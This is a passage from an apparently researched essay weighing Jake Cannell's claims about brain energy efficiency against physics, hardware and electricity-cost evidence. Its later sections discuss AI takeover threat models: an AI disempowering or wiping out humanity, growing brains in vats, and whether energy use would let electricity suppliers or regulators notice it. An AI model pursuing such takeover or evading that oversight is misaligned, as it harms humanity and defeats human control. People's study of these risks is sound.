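Cannell replied with product specifications. One 15-metre copper cable uses 0.5 watts at 40 billion bits per second, or about 0.8 fJ per bit per millimetre. He took this as rough agreement with his model, but it is less than half the limit he had just set. The figure is advertised, so it doesn't strictly meet his demand for a measurement. It also includes the power used by the electronics at each end, so the wire itself must lose even less.

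The physicist spxtr, who works on nanoelectronics, then calculated in three steps the heat lost in 100 metres of a thick, rigid coaxial cable.

1. At 5 gigahertz, the cable weakens a signal by a stated 10.9 decibels over 100 metres. If 1 watt goes in, 10^(−1.09) of it, or 81 milliwatts, comes out, and 919 milliwatts turn into heat. (spxtr wrote 94 and 906 milliwatts, a small slip.)
2. Thermal noise at 100 °C in a band 5 gigahertz wide has a power of kT times the bandwidth, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ watts. Claude Shannon's formula for the most information a noisy channel can carry is the bandwidth times log₂(1 + signal/noise). Here it gives about 158 billion bits per second.
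3. Dividing the 919 milliwatts by that rate and by 100,000 millimetres gives 0.058 fJ per bit per millimetre.

This is about 170 times below the bottom of Cannell's range for chip wires and 35 times below the minimum he gave for any wire.

The second step is unrealistic, because no receiver could read 32 bits from each hertz of bandwidth, but the conclusion holds without it. If the sender put in only 1 milliwatt and sent 5 billion simple on-off pulses per second, the signal at the far end would still be some tens of millivolts, with millions of times the power of the noise. The loss would be about 0.002 fJ per bit per millimetre.

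DaemonicSigil reached a similar result without assuming a particular cable. Combining Shannon's formula with the formula for thermal noise gives a minimum energy per received bit of kT × x / log₂(1 + x), where x is the ratio of signal to noise. As x shrinks, this falls to kT ln 2, the same as the Landauer limit. That energy is enough for the entire line as long as the line loses little of the signal. With typical cable losses and a tenfold allowance for inefficient repeaters, DaemonicSigil estimated that a bit needs about kT per foot. Cannell's model had assumed roughly that much per nanometre, which is about 300 million times higher.

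Erdil had thought the tile model looked unphysical but doubted that anyone could beat its numbers by much. He found the coaxial calculation fairly convincing, pending Cannell's answer.

Cannell said that real coaxial systems use 1 to 5 fJ per bit per millimetre, far more than spxtr's figure, but these are again figures for whole devices. He then tried to derive the loss from how electrons scatter in copper and got about 0.01 fJ, which he multiplied by a guessed factor of 100 for other losses to get near the observed values. He also proposed that in larger wires the tiles should be as long as the distance an electron travels between collisions, which is about 40 nanometres in copper. This makes the model much harder to test. If a tile can be 1 to 40 nanometres long and hold 0.02 to 1 electronvolt, the predicted energy can vary by a factor of about 2,000, and agreement within a factor of ten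 is no longer strong evidence for the model.

Thick cables can carry bits through ordinary metal with far less energy than Cannell's model allows, so no general law of the kind he proposed exists. But they are weak evidence of how little energy the wires on a chip could use. In a long cable, each pulse only has to charge the stretch it is passing through, and it carries most of its energy with it. A signal at 1 gigahertz is about 30 centimetres long, far longer than any wire on a chip, so a chip has to charge and discharge the whole wire each time its value changes. DaemonicSigil conceded this and said the cable argument would not apply to chips.

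### What sets the energy of a real wire

Each time a chip wire switches between its two voltages, it gives off ½CV² of energy, where C is its capacitance and V is the voltage difference. One of Intel's manufacturing processes has a wire capacitance of 0.15 femtofarads per micrometre, according to a figure quoted under Byrnes's post. That gives 19 fJ per millimetre of wire at half a volt and 75 fJ at 1 volt. Byrnes used a rounder, slightly lower capacitance and estimated about 11 fJ per bit per millimetre. Standard circuit theory therefore predicts the measured range as well as the tile model does, and it also covers cables and low voltages, where the tile model fails.

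It also explains why shrinking chips has not reduced the energy their wires use per millimetre. Capacitance per millimetre depends on the ratio of a wire's distance from its neighbours to its thickness. Shrinking everything together leaves that ratio unchanged, so the energy per millimetre stays the same unless the voltage falls.

The match in capacitance is less surprising than Cannell thought. Intel's 0.15 femtofarads per micrometre is 150 picofarads per metre, which is close to his 130. But his inputs were 1 volt and about 1 nanometre, and the constant of nature that sets a wire's capacitance also relates those two scales. Two electrons 1 nanometre apart repel each other with an energy of 1.4 electronvolts, which is why electronvolts and nanometres appear together throughout the physics of solids. Almost any estimate built from one electron, 1 volt and 1 nanometre will therefore be within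 a factor of ten or so of the value for a real wire. Byrnes made the same point when he attributed the agreement to "the magic of dimensional analysis".

| Case | fJ per bit per millimetre |
|---|---|
| Cannell's tiles, 1 eV each | 100 |
| Cannell's tiles, 0.1 eV each | 10 |
| Byrnes's estimate for an ordinary chip at 0.5 volts | 11 |
| Cannell's cable examples, with their electronics | 0.8 to 5 |
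| spxtr's coaxial cable, heat in the cable only | 0.06 |
| Byrnes's miniature cable at 10 millivolts | 0.0012 |

Of the quantities that set a wire's energy use, voltage could fall the most. Byrnes, who credits the idea to the Berkeley engineer Eli Yablonovitch, points out that wires need far less voltage than switches. As a transistor switches off, its current falls at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts, because heat keeps pushing some electrons over the barrier, so turning it off properly takes about 500 millivolts. A wire only has to carry a signal that stands out from electrical noise, which Byrnes estimates takes about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use 500 millivolts for both because it is simple. Since energy rises with the square of the voltage, the wires use about half a million times the energy they need (Byrnes rounds this to a million).

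That gap narrows on short wires. A wire with Intel's capacitance per unit length stores 1 electronvolt at about 1.5 millivolts if it is a millimetre long, 15 millivolts if it is 10 micrometres long, and nearly half a volt if it is 10 nanometres long. At 10 nanometres no saving remains, and Cannell's figure of about 1 electronvolt per element is roughly right. At 10 micrometres, the saving could still be about a thousandfold.

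Saving energy this way requires a receiver that can detect a few millivolts and uses less energy than the wire saves. Byrnes lists several candidates, including a tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor, made from two coupled blocks of a material that changes shape under voltage. A group at IBM worked on this and seems to have given up. Another candidate is a mechanical switch whose moving arm carries 10 to 1,000 electron charges, so that a small voltage exerts a large force on it. Such switches tend to stick and wear out. Transistors that rely on quantum tunnelling might also work at lower voltages, though Byrnes was not certain that they do even in theory. He saw no law of physics ruling out the overall approach, but he didn't expect commercial chips to use it soon. He also thought the question made no difference to the dangers of AI, since he doesn't regard energy as the constraint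 that matters.

The links that engineers have built support his caution. One of Cannell's sources describes an on-chip link from 2013 that used 40 fJ per bit per millimetre even at a reduced voltage. Light loses almost no energy in transit, but converting electrical signals to light and back uses energy at any distance. The optical link that Cannell cited as the best available in 2022 used about 5,000 fJ per bit, so it used less energy than a wire at 100 fJ per bit per millimetre only beyond 5 centimetres, which is wider than a typical chip. Light's wavelength is also about a thousand times longer than an electron's, which makes optical parts bulky. Byrnes agreed with Cannell that optics would not replace most of the wiring inside chips, and knew of no plan that could replace even 90 per cent of it.

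In his reply to Byrnes's post, Cannell regretted calling his limit "fundamental" and described it instead as a trade-off between size, speed and energy. His evidence was that evolution and engineers had arrived at similar energy use. The thinnest axons use about 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, and axons wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation, use about 5, similar to chip wires and cables.

An axon is also a capacitor, though, which explains much of this agreement. Cell membrane holds about 1 microfarad per square centimetre, so an axon 0.3 micrometres thick has about 60 times the capacitance of a chip wire of the same length. Its voltage changes by only a tenth of a volt, so the energy needed to charge it, ½CV², is about 47 fJ per millimetre. Myelin cuts the capacitance, and the axon then has to renew the spike only at gaps in the insulation, up to about a millimetre apart. Evolution therefore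 did find a way to make long wires use about a twentieth as much energy per millimetre. But the insulation takes up room, which makes the brain larger and its other wires longer.

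## Are the brain's size and slow signals forced by heat?

A smaller brain would use less energy on wiring, but Cannell thinks heat is part of what keeps the brain from shrinking. In *Brain Efficiency* he estimates that the brain's radius is 10 to 100 times larger than its parts require, and he argues that a much smaller brain running on the same power would overheat. He argues similarly that neurons are slow because faster signalling would take more power than a body can spare.

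### How small could a brain be?

Cannell estimates how far the brain could shrink by adding up the volume of its synapses and wires at their smallest. By his formula, an 8-bit analogue synapse needs about 100,000 charge carriers, and he allows each of them about a cubic nanometre. If a tenth of the brain's 200 trillion synapses are that large, together they fill 2 × 10¹⁸ cubic nanometres. A billion metres of wire one nanometre thick adds another 10¹⁸. The brain occupies about a litre, or 10²⁴ cubic nanometres, which is some 300,000 times the total. The cube root of 300,000 is about 70, so Cannell puts the possible reduction in radius at no more than 100 times. He thinks 10 times is more likely, because long wires have to be thick to carry signals quickly. Living wires may not be able to shrink at all, since Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* says the human axon may already be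 at or close to its physical limit.

A brain with a tenth of the radius has a hundredth of the surface. To turn this into a temperature, Cannell uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which gives the heat that a perfectly black object radiates:

power per square metre = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴

He assumes that 10 watts leave through 0.01 square metres, which is 1,000 watts per square metre, about the strength of full sunlight. The law then gives 364 kelvin (91 °C), which he describes as enough to boil the blood. Cutting the radius to a tenth multiplies the power per square metre by 100 and the temperature by 3.16, and he arrives at about 1,180 kelvin. For a hundredth of the radius he gives 3,750 kelvin and compares it to the surface of the Sun, though the Sun's surface is about 2,000 degrees hotter.

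His surface area is too small, although the formula itself is the larger problem. A one-litre sphere has 0.048 square metres of surface, for which the law gives 246 kelvin for the full-sized brain, well below freezing. The brain with a tenth of the radius would reach about 780 kelvin, still far too hot for tissue.

### Heat leaves through the blood

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong, objected in 2023 that the Stefan-Boltzmann law describes an object cooling by radiation alone. Brains and chips cool by touching something colder. Blood carries the brain's heat to nearly two square metres of skin, and the coolant in a data centre carries heat to equipment outside the building. Karbowski (2009), in *Thermodynamic constraints on fiber diameter, neural activity, and brain temperature*, attributes the brain's heat balance mainly to the pumps that move sodium and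 potassium, to blood flow and to conduction. Cannell's essay mentions that people cool their brains by sweating over their whole skin. Cannell later accepted that this partly separates the size of the brain from the size of the surface that cools it, and guessed that the effect was perhaps a factor of ten.

Wentworth also objected that a smaller brain would use less power because its wires would be shorter. He argued that halving the radius would halve the power and quarter the surface area, doubling the heat through each square centimetre. But the heat would have half as far to travel, so the same temperature difference would produce twice the gradient, enough to remove the heat without the brain getting hotter. He wasn't confident that this last step would hold in practice.

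Cannell replied that shrinking a brain shortens its wires but does not reduce the energy its synapses use. Both claims can be checked with the formula for a sphere that produces heat evenly and loses it by conduction. The centre is warmer than the surface by P/(8πkR), where P is the power, k the material's thermal conductivity and R the radius. If all the power went into wires, P would fall in proportion to R and the difference would stay the same, as Wentworth said. If half of it goes into synapses, a brain with a tenth of the radius uses 5.5 watts instead of 10, and the difference grows 5.5 times. So Cannell is right that shrinking increases the temperature difference, but by much less than his temperatures suggest. Wentworth cited evidence that the brain is at most about 2.5 degrees warmer than its blood, and pointed out that a machine could be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which would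 allow a difference nearly a hundred times larger. The colder coolant would not save energy overall, because pumping the heat back up to room temperature uses about as much energy as the cold saves.

By a rough calculation, a living brain shrunk to a tenth of its radius would run short of oxygen before it overheated, if it used the same power. About 750 millilitres of blood now pass through the brain each minute, enough to remove 10 watts while warming by only a fifth of a degree. The shrunken brain would have a volume of one cubic centimetre. If its blood could warm by 3 degrees, it would need about 50 millilitres a minute for cooling, some 70 times the present flow for each cubic centimetre of tissue. To get enough oxygen, it would need roughly 250 millilitres a minute, even if it took up all the oxygen that reached it, rather than about a third as the brain does now.

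Cannell said he had meant the temperatures only as a starting point, showing how hot a device would get with no coolant, as in outer space. He agreed that the brain is nowhere near the limits of cooling technology, but thought this mostly irrelevant because pumping coolant takes energy and the brain has little to spare. He also called the scaling of temperature with size one of his less central claims, and doubted that correcting it would change his conclusion much.

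That is fair for his estimates of energy per operation, which don't depend on cooling. But Wentworth asked what the size argument contributes to a forecast about AI. Another reader had summarised it charitably as the claim that the brain could be smaller, but that cooling is a heavy burden for an animal. Wentworth tentatively accepted this summary and answered that the argument has almost no bearing on AI takeoff, because engineers can pay for cooling. The reader still saw some value in it. If evolution had left the brain too big by mistake, that would have suggested that it had missed other improvements too, and the reader would have expected a faster takeoff.

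### Why neurons are slow

The brain's low voltage does not explain its slowness. A transistor switches faster the further its supply voltage exceeds its threshold, the voltage at which it turns on. Neurons run at about 70 millivolts with a threshold near 55, but Cannell calculates that a digital circuit at those voltages could run at megahertz rates, a thousand times faster than the quickest neurons. Axon speed is also reasonably well matched to the firing rate. In the millisecond that one spike takes, a signal in the fastest axons covers 10 centimetres, roughly the size of the brain, and a chip's signals cover about the same distance in one clock cycle.

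Cannell attributes the brain's slow speed to limits on power. He imagines a machine that works like a brain, with each artificial synapse both storing a weight and multiplying by it. At the brain's speed, with a top rate of 1 kilohertz, it would use 10 watts. If the energy per operation stays the same, power rises in proportion to speed, so the machine would use about 10 kilowatts at a megahertz and 10 megawatts at a gigahertz. He adds that the gigahertz version would be hotter than the surface of the Sun, but this assumes a machine the size of a brain with no coolant.

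A machine doesn't have to be the size of a brain either. At a megahertz, a signal moving at half the speed of light covers 150 metres in one cycle, so the machine could fill a large room without slowing down, though its longer wires would use more energy. The gigahertz version would have to stay within about 15 centimetres to keep its parts in step. Even there, a reader of the essay calculated that water moving at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres, and warming from 0 to 100 °C, would carry away 400 megawatts, forty times what is needed. (The calculation leaves out the power for the pumps and the difficulty of getting heat from each synapse to the nearest pipe.)

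With only 10 watts available, though, slowness makes sense. Suppose 10 watts is enough for 10¹⁴ memory reads a second. A brain can use them to read 10¹⁴ stored values once a second each, while a chip running at a gigahertz can use them to read 100,000 values a billion times a second each. Cannell argues that the large, slow memory is more powerful, because a learner has to keep what it has learned. He estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime, which is also about what the synapses can hold at 5 bits each, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. The match is weak evidence, since it depends on how much he assumes the eye's images can be compressed, and a learner needs to keep only a small part of what it sees. His general point about memory is stronger, because a very fast machine with room for only 100,000 values would keep having to relearn what it had forgotten.

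### Why chips run many copies more easily than one fast one

Speed of thought depends on how quickly the whole network can update. A graphics chip has to share its arithmetic units among a vast number of simulated synapses, so its clock can run a million times faster than a neuron without the simulated mind thinking that much faster.

Cannell puts a brain-sized network at about 2 × 10¹⁴ weights. By his figures, a GPU from around 2021 has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold them, so the network must be spread over about 1,000 GPUs. At the memory speed he used to estimate training time, these GPUs can together read the whole network about five times a second. He assumes a person needs 200 milliseconds for one word or one glance, so five updates a second is roughly human speed.

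At that speed the arithmetic units are nearly idle, because they could do a thousand multiplications for every weight that arrives. They can be kept busy by multiplying each weight by the signals of a thousand separate copies of the network before fetching the next. The 1,000 GPUs then run 1,000 agents at about human speed, using about 1 megawatt in total. Running a single agent would require the same 1,000 GPUs.

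Cannell told one critic that a million GPUs would then run 1,000 different brains, with 1,000 copies of each, rather than one brain 1,000 times faster. This is too strong as a general rule, because spreading one network over more chips leaves each chip with fewer weights to process, so each step finishes sooner. But the chips then have to exchange results more often, and the delay between them eventually limits the speed. Most of their memory is also left empty, which makes the fast copy expensive.

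### How fast do language models think?

Language models provide a partial test. A model writes one token at a time (about three-quarters of an English word on average) and has to read its active weights again for each token. Commercial services for large models commonly deliver about 50 to 100 tokens a second to each user. In May 2025 Nvidia reported about 1,000 tokens a second for one user of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, reported about 2,500 for the same model. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model that runs on Cerebras hardware at more than 1,000 tokens a second.

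Cannell estimates that a person thinks in words at about five words a second. By that measure, the ordinary services generate text roughly 7 to 15 times faster than a person thinks, and the Cerebras system about 375 times faster.

These speeds fit Cannell's account of memory. Cerebras achieves them by storing weights on the wafer beside the arithmetic units, which is a step towards the brain's arrangement. Maverick is also small, with about 400 billion weights, one five-hundredth of the number of synapses in the brain, and it uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. At 2,500 tokens a second, it reads about 4 × 10¹³ weights per second, less than half Cannell's figure for the brain's synaptic operations. A network that used 2 × 10¹⁴ weights for every token would need about 12,000 times as many reads to run at the same speed. So Cannell's view that GPUs would not soon run a brain-sized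 network 1,000 times faster than a brain has held up.

How much this limits AI depends on whether human-level work needs a network of that size, and the memory argument doesn't settle that question. A fast model may still be slow to reach an answer, because models that reason in text may write thousands of tokens on a problem that a person solves at a glance, and they have to wait for any experiment or program they start. Reading is much faster than writing, because a model can process all the words of an existing text at once. Cannell made this comparison himself, estimating that GPT-4 ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than a brain during training.

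### "At the same clock rate"

Cannell claims that a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain running at the same clock rate. Wentworth pointed out that this condition rules out any difference in hardware speed, so the claim is only about the number of steps. Because neurons are slow, evolution had to find ways of thinking that use few sequential steps, and Cannell believes the brain is close to the minimum. His main evidence is that people recognise objects in about a tenth of a second, which is time for only about a dozen steps. This is good evidence for vision but much weaker evidence for planning a project or proving a theorem, where fast serial computing may help more.

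Even if the brain uses the fewest possible steps, copying that feature would make an artificial brain faster. Cannell told Wentworth that digital superintelligences can think much faster than people, provided their designs are brain-like in needing few steps. The power required can be calculated from his estimates of 10 watts for a brain-like machine and 1 kilowatt for each agent on GPUs.

| Speed compared with a person | Time for a year's thinking | Power at brain-like efficiency | Power at GPU efficiency |
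|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 10 watts | 1 kilowatt |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 10 kilowatts | 1 megawatt |
| 1 million | 31 seconds | 10 megawatts | 1 gigawatt |

The last column counts only energy, since real GPUs would run into the memory problem long before they reached those speeds. Nobody has built the brain-like machine in the third column at full scale. A year's thinking takes the same energy in every row, 88 kilowatt-hours at brain-like efficiency, because a faster machine finishes sooner. On Cannell's assumptions, then, faster thought is just as efficient but needs more power at once and more cooling.

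In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Gietelink Oldenziel stated the claim as being that the brain is near the frontier for practical 10-watt computers in size, speed, heat and energy. When he closed the contest, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he left out the wattage and described the claim as being about a fundamental physical frontier. The claim about speed depends on the wattage. An animal that finds its own food cannot feed a 10-kilowatt brain, but Cannell estimated that 10,000 GPUs, about 1 per cent of the million he assumed were in use in 2023, draw 10 megawatts.

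Cannell expects developers to use that freedom. He thinks brain-like chips will eventually replace GPUs, and to explain why, he compared two systems of the same price. The GPU system would run 1,000 copies of one mind at human speed, while the brain-like system would run 1,000 copies each of 1,000 different minds at 100 times human speed.

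## Does energy efficiency matter if an AI can use far more energy?

Even if Cannell is right that nobody can build a 10-watt machine much better than a brain, AI developers have no reason to stop at 10 watts. Vaniver, a commenter on Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, replied that efficiency is a ratio, so a brain could be as good as possible per joule and still do badly per dollar or per hour. AI might be valuable mainly because it saves something other than energy. Human brains run on so little power because they evolved when food was scarce and cooling was difficult, whereas Vaniver could put 200 watts through a graphics card at home for almost nothing. Vaniver could also add a second card with only mild inconvenience, which is basically impossible with a brain.

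### Birds and planes

Vaniver compared brains with birds. A bird flies a long way per calorie, but an airline can buy jet fuel very cheaply, and its passengers care how long it takes to get from New York to London. Someone reasoning as Cannell does would have expected planes to improve slowly while engineers struggled to match birds. Vaniver thought that planes had instead had a fast takeoff, at least technically. Racing planes were flying faster than a peregrine falcon dives by 1923, but that was twenty years after the first powered flight, which would be too long to count as a fast takeoff for AI.

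In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) had already used the comparison to attack arguments that powerful AI must be far off. He argued that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that such an AI will be hard to build, because evolution tends to make things complicated and efficient even where a simple, wasteful design would serve people nearly as well, or better.

Planes are less wasteful than the comparison suggests. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* multiplies a flyer's weight by the distance it covers and divides by the energy it uses. A Boeing 747, a wandering albatross and a monarch butterfly all score about the same. The 747 flies about fifteen times as fast as the albatross and carries hundreds of people because it is enormous and burns fuel at around 100 megawatts. It is therefore a poor example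 of a wasteful design winning, but a better answer to Cannell, because a machine no more efficient than a bird could still do things no bird can.

### What would the electricity cost?

In a comment on Cannell's essay, Kokotajlo asked who would care if an AI used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as the mathematician John von Neumann, provided it was smarter than him in every way and thought a thousand times faster. Cannell answered that energy efficiency can't be irrelevant, because nobody could afford to train an AI that used a billion times as much energy as a brain. Kokotajlo replied that an AI that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese a second would not be viable either, but nobody studies the cheese efficiency of AI.

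They disagreed less than this suggests, since both thought that a factor of a billion would stop a project but a factor of a hundred or a thousand would not. Steven Byrnes made the same point in 2023. He said that if an AI matched a person but used a thousand times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost well under his local minimum wage.

An AI that used a thousand times as much power as the 20-watt human brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what large American customers pay, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, compared with a federal minimum wage of $7.25. Running it nonstop for a year would cost $17,520. That is more than a minimum-wage worker earns for about 2,000 hours of work, but the AI would run for 8,760 hours.

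| Power per agent | Compared with a 10-watt brain | Electricity per hour | Electricity per year | Agents that 5 terawatts could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 watts | 1 | 0.1 cents | $8.76 | 500 billion |
| 1 kilowatt | 100 | 10 cents | $876 | 5 billion |
| 20 kilowatts | 2,000 | $2 | $17,520 | 250 million |
| 100 kilowatts | 10,000 | $10 | $87,600 | 50 million |

The electricity for an AI drawing about 72 kilowatts, some 7,000 times the power of a brain, would cost as much per hour as the federal minimum wage. Cannell gave a similar limit, writing that an AI 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a person could not compete with human workers.

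Cannell estimated that power and cooling for his 1-kilowatt agent would cost $2,000 a year, which is on the high side because it implies about 23 cents per kilowatt-hour. He put the cost of renting the hardware at $5,000 a year on vast.ai, a marketplace where people rent out GPUs, and at least $20,000 for data-centre GPUs. Electricity is then a tenth of the higher bill. In 2025, renting an Nvidia H100 chip typically cost $2 to $3 an hour, and the chip used perhaps 15 cents of electricity an hour, including its share of the server and cooling. Kokotajlo's guess that energy makes up less than 10 per cent of the cost of computing has held up.

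Cannell expects electricity to make up a growing share of the cost of renting chips. Most of the rent now covers depreciation, because better chips quickly replace old ones. If chips stop improving, owners can keep them for longer, so they lose value more slowly.

### Cannell's replies

Cannell agreed that energy would not be a tight constraint on the first human-level agents, but he thought they would be expensive for other reasons. An agent costing $20,000 a year would have little or no advantage over low-paid manual workers and perhaps a tenfold advantage over programmers and researchers. Once such agents existed, demand for GPUs would raise their price until the advantage disappeared or chip factories caught up with demand.

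Kokotajlo accepted that an agent duller than a dull person would not transform the economy at $20,000 a year. But he thought a few more years of research, or possibly only months or days, would produce one smarter than a smart person for the same price. He thought the rise in GPU prices was unimportant, since uranium prices probably also rose after the invention of nuclear weapons. Higher prices would determine who got to use the agents first, and an AI company with its own chips would not need to rent any.

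Cannell's second reply was that power limits the number of agents. He put the world's power production at under 5 terawatts, which would support only 250 million agents at 20 kilowatts each. That figure is reasonable for electricity, which averaged about 3.5 terawatts in 2024, but the world's total energy use is several times higher. 250 million agents is far fewer than the 8 billion people alive, but because they never sleep, they would do the work of more than a billion full-time employees.

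The International Energy Agency (2025), in *Energy and AI*, estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. That averages 47 gigawatts, enough to run 2.4 million of these agents, which together would work as many hours as 10 million full-time workers. UNESCO counted about 9 million full-time researchers in the world in 2018. So even if each agent used a thousand times the brain's power, the electricity that data centres already use could in principle run a research workforce as large as humanity's.

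Cannell's argument is stronger for robots, because a mobile robot has to carry its energy. A humanoid robot has a battery of around 2 kilowatt-hours. Even if the robot stayed still, a 20-kilowatt mind would drain the battery in six minutes and a 1-kilowatt mind in two hours, while a 10-watt brain could run on it for eight days. Cannell thinks this partly explains why robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, and expects it to keep lagging until neuromorphic chips improve. But as Byrnes suggested, a robot can do most of its thinking in a data centre and communicate by radio. A signal takes about a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres and back through optical fibre. Real networks are slower, so the robot would still need a small processor on board to keep its balance.

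### A brain the size of a factory

Oliver Habryka replied to Cannell that a superintelligence would "make a brain the size of a factory" and easily outcompete or destroy humanity. He thought the output of a single power station would probably be enough, and that 10 to 30 orders of magnitude of improvement were available without packing computation more densely. The lower figure is reasonable, since the world's electricity use is about eleven orders of magnitude greater than one brain's energy use. The upper figure is too high, because the Sun's entire output is only 25 orders of magnitude above a brain's.

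Cannell asked for the calculation and also did one himself. A typical power station produces 1 gigawatt, enough to run about a million GPUs. By the estimate he used, Nvidia was then making fewer than 100,000 high-end data-centre chips a year, so it would have to grow about tenfold to supply them. TSMC would have to double its output, and the site would cost over $100 billion. He thought even 100,000 copies of the resulting model probably could not disempower humanity.

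Engineers took only a few years to overcome the obstacles Cannell listed. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs in a year. Nvidia counted each device as two GPUs because it contains two pieces of silicon, so this was three million devices, still about thirty times the output Cannell had assumed. By then, several companies were building sites that would draw a gigawatt or more. Cannell was right that nobody could have done this in weeks. It took a huge increase in spending by many companies, which an AI acting alone and in secret in 2023 could not have brought about.

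Cannell had also said in passing that, in the longer term, the same power station could run 100 million brain-like AIs at 10 watts each. Habryka took this as an admission that energy was not a bottleneck, and said the real bottleneck was GPU production, which Cannell's post did not discuss. Cannell replied that the two are connected, because shrinking transistors has made chips both cheaper and more energy-efficient, so when shrinking stops helping, power becomes a more direct limit. He added that GPU power consumption was already roughly doubling with each generation.

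### Did chips run out before electricity?

Byrnes predicted in 2023 that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity to run them, and that making more chips would be far harder than making enough solar cells to power them. Cannell agreed that GPU production was "by far the current bottleneck".

They were right at first. Buyers waited months for Nvidia's chips in 2023. That September, TSMC's chairman said a shortage of advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, would last about a year and a half.

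By late 2025 some companies had the opposite problem. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said that power was now the company's biggest problem, rather than a surplus or shortage of chips, and that it might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in. According to *Energy and AI*, a company can build a data centre in two to three years, but new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies. The agency estimated that delays in connecting to the grid put about a fifth of planned data-centre projects at risk. New power stations also wait for connections, and a typical American plant finished in 2023 had applied for one about five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Some developers have avoided the wait by burning gas on site, as xAI did in Memphis.

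Byrnes's prediction still looks right, however, when measured against the world's total supply. A Blackwell device uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rack and the cooling, so a year's output of three million needs 6 gigawatts. The solar panels installed worldwide in 2024 had a capacity of at least 450 gigawatts and produce nearly 70 gigawatts on average over days, nights and seasons, more than ten times what those devices need. At three million devices a year, Nvidia would take almost 600 years to make enough to use all the world's electricity. The shortage Nadella described was of power at a particular place by a particular date.

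Energy efficiency matters a great deal even if an AI can use far more energy, because the amount of computing a site can do is the power of its grid connection multiplied by the operations its chips do per joule. A company that doubles the efficiency of its chips can run twice as many agents on the same grid connection. If silicon chips can become only about three times as energy-efficient as those of 2021, as Cannell expects, and nobody finds a better kind of chip, most further growth in computing will have to come from new power connections, which take years.

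### How much energy does a task take?

The 1-kilowatt and 20-kilowatt figures are guesses about AI agents that did not exist when Cannell and Byrnes discussed them, but companies have since published measurements of real systems. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including energy for idle machines and cooling. A 20-watt brain uses that much in 43 seconds. Few people could research and write a reply to a typical question that quickly, so the model may already use less energy than a person's brain would on the same request.

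Longer tasks use much more energy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in February 2025 that a question with a document of about 100,000 tokens attached could take 40 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in two hours, and a person would need around five hours to read a document of that length, about 75,000 words.

These comparisons leave out the energy used in training, and the person may understand the document better. They also don't show that a chip is more efficient than a synapse, because the models do far fewer operations than a brain does in the time a person would need. But they show that a machine with less efficient parts can use less energy to do a job, as a computer can when it sorts a list. Forecasts that multiply the energy of a synaptic operation by the size of a brain can therefore greatly overestimate the energy needed for useful work. Underestimates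 are possible too, since an agent that works for hours and calls a model thousands of times may use much more energy than the tasks compared here.

### Can limited energy keep an AI below human ability?

Cannell thought energy would tightly constrain a superintelligence, even if it did not constrain the first human-level agents. He argued that a system able to overpower humanity must, almost by definition, have more intelligence than humanity, and so must need computing and energy on the same scale. The commenter Yonadav concluded that a self-improving AI would stall at around a billion brain-equivalents until it could greatly increase the world's energy supply. At that size it would be roughly as intelligent as human civilisation, but much better coordinated. Yonadav had previously imagined such an AI going far beyond that before it stopped.

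Kokotajlo thought humans would have lost control long before then. He also objected to measuring ability by energy. SpaceX employees use about as many calories as the same number of high-school pupils, he said, but nobody would claim the two groups differ only in coordination. Cannell replied that the difference is knowledge and training. That is true, but it is also a reason to doubt the limit, since two groups with the same energy budget can have very different abilities. Cannell added that a smaller number of minds larger than ours, trained on more than human experience, might have a strong advantage.

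A reader of the prize thread made a similar point about speed. Cannell had written that all the world's energy could run a few billion agents at human speed, or millions that think a thousand times faster. The reader asked whether the faster agents alone wouldn't transform the world, especially since Einstein's brain used no more power than anyone else's.

Byrnes's example of brains grown in vats shows most clearly how an AI could gain ability without becoming more energy-efficient, because it assumes no improvement on the neuron. He suggested that an AI that mastered synthetic biology could fill warehouses with millions of living brains, each larger than a person could carry around. Liquid at 1 °C would cool them better than blood does, and each could control a distant robot body by radio. A million 20-watt brains would need 20 megawatts, or about 110 tonnes of glucose a day, which is well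 within the capacity of a large corn-processing plant. Nobody knows how to do this, and researchers have so far grown only small neural circuits. That larger brains would be smarter is also a guess, though Cannell's view that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain supports it.

Cannell objected that these brains would take too long to train. Byrnes agreed that this rules them out in a sudden takeoff, but not in a slower scenario. He thinks an AI with a few robots and some solar panels could spend decades rebuilding industry, and could grow brains if it never managed to make chips. This is his reply to people who tell him that an AI would never wipe out humanity because it would need humans to run the chip factories.

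He also thought an AI might not need many minds to take over. Hitler and Stalin each gained power over a noticeable fraction of humanity with one brain. Both had millions of followers, whom an AI would have to recruit or replace, but neither man's brain used an unusual amount of energy.

Yonadav pointed out that a limit on energy is useful in practice because, if an AI needs a lot more power to become much more capable, electricity companies and regulators might notice it trying. Kokotajlo found this fairly plausible, since nobody can hide a supercomputer from its electricity supplier. He didn't find it very reassuring, though, because he had never expected the danger to come from a secret project in a basement.

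### Which routes to takeoff depend on better hardware?

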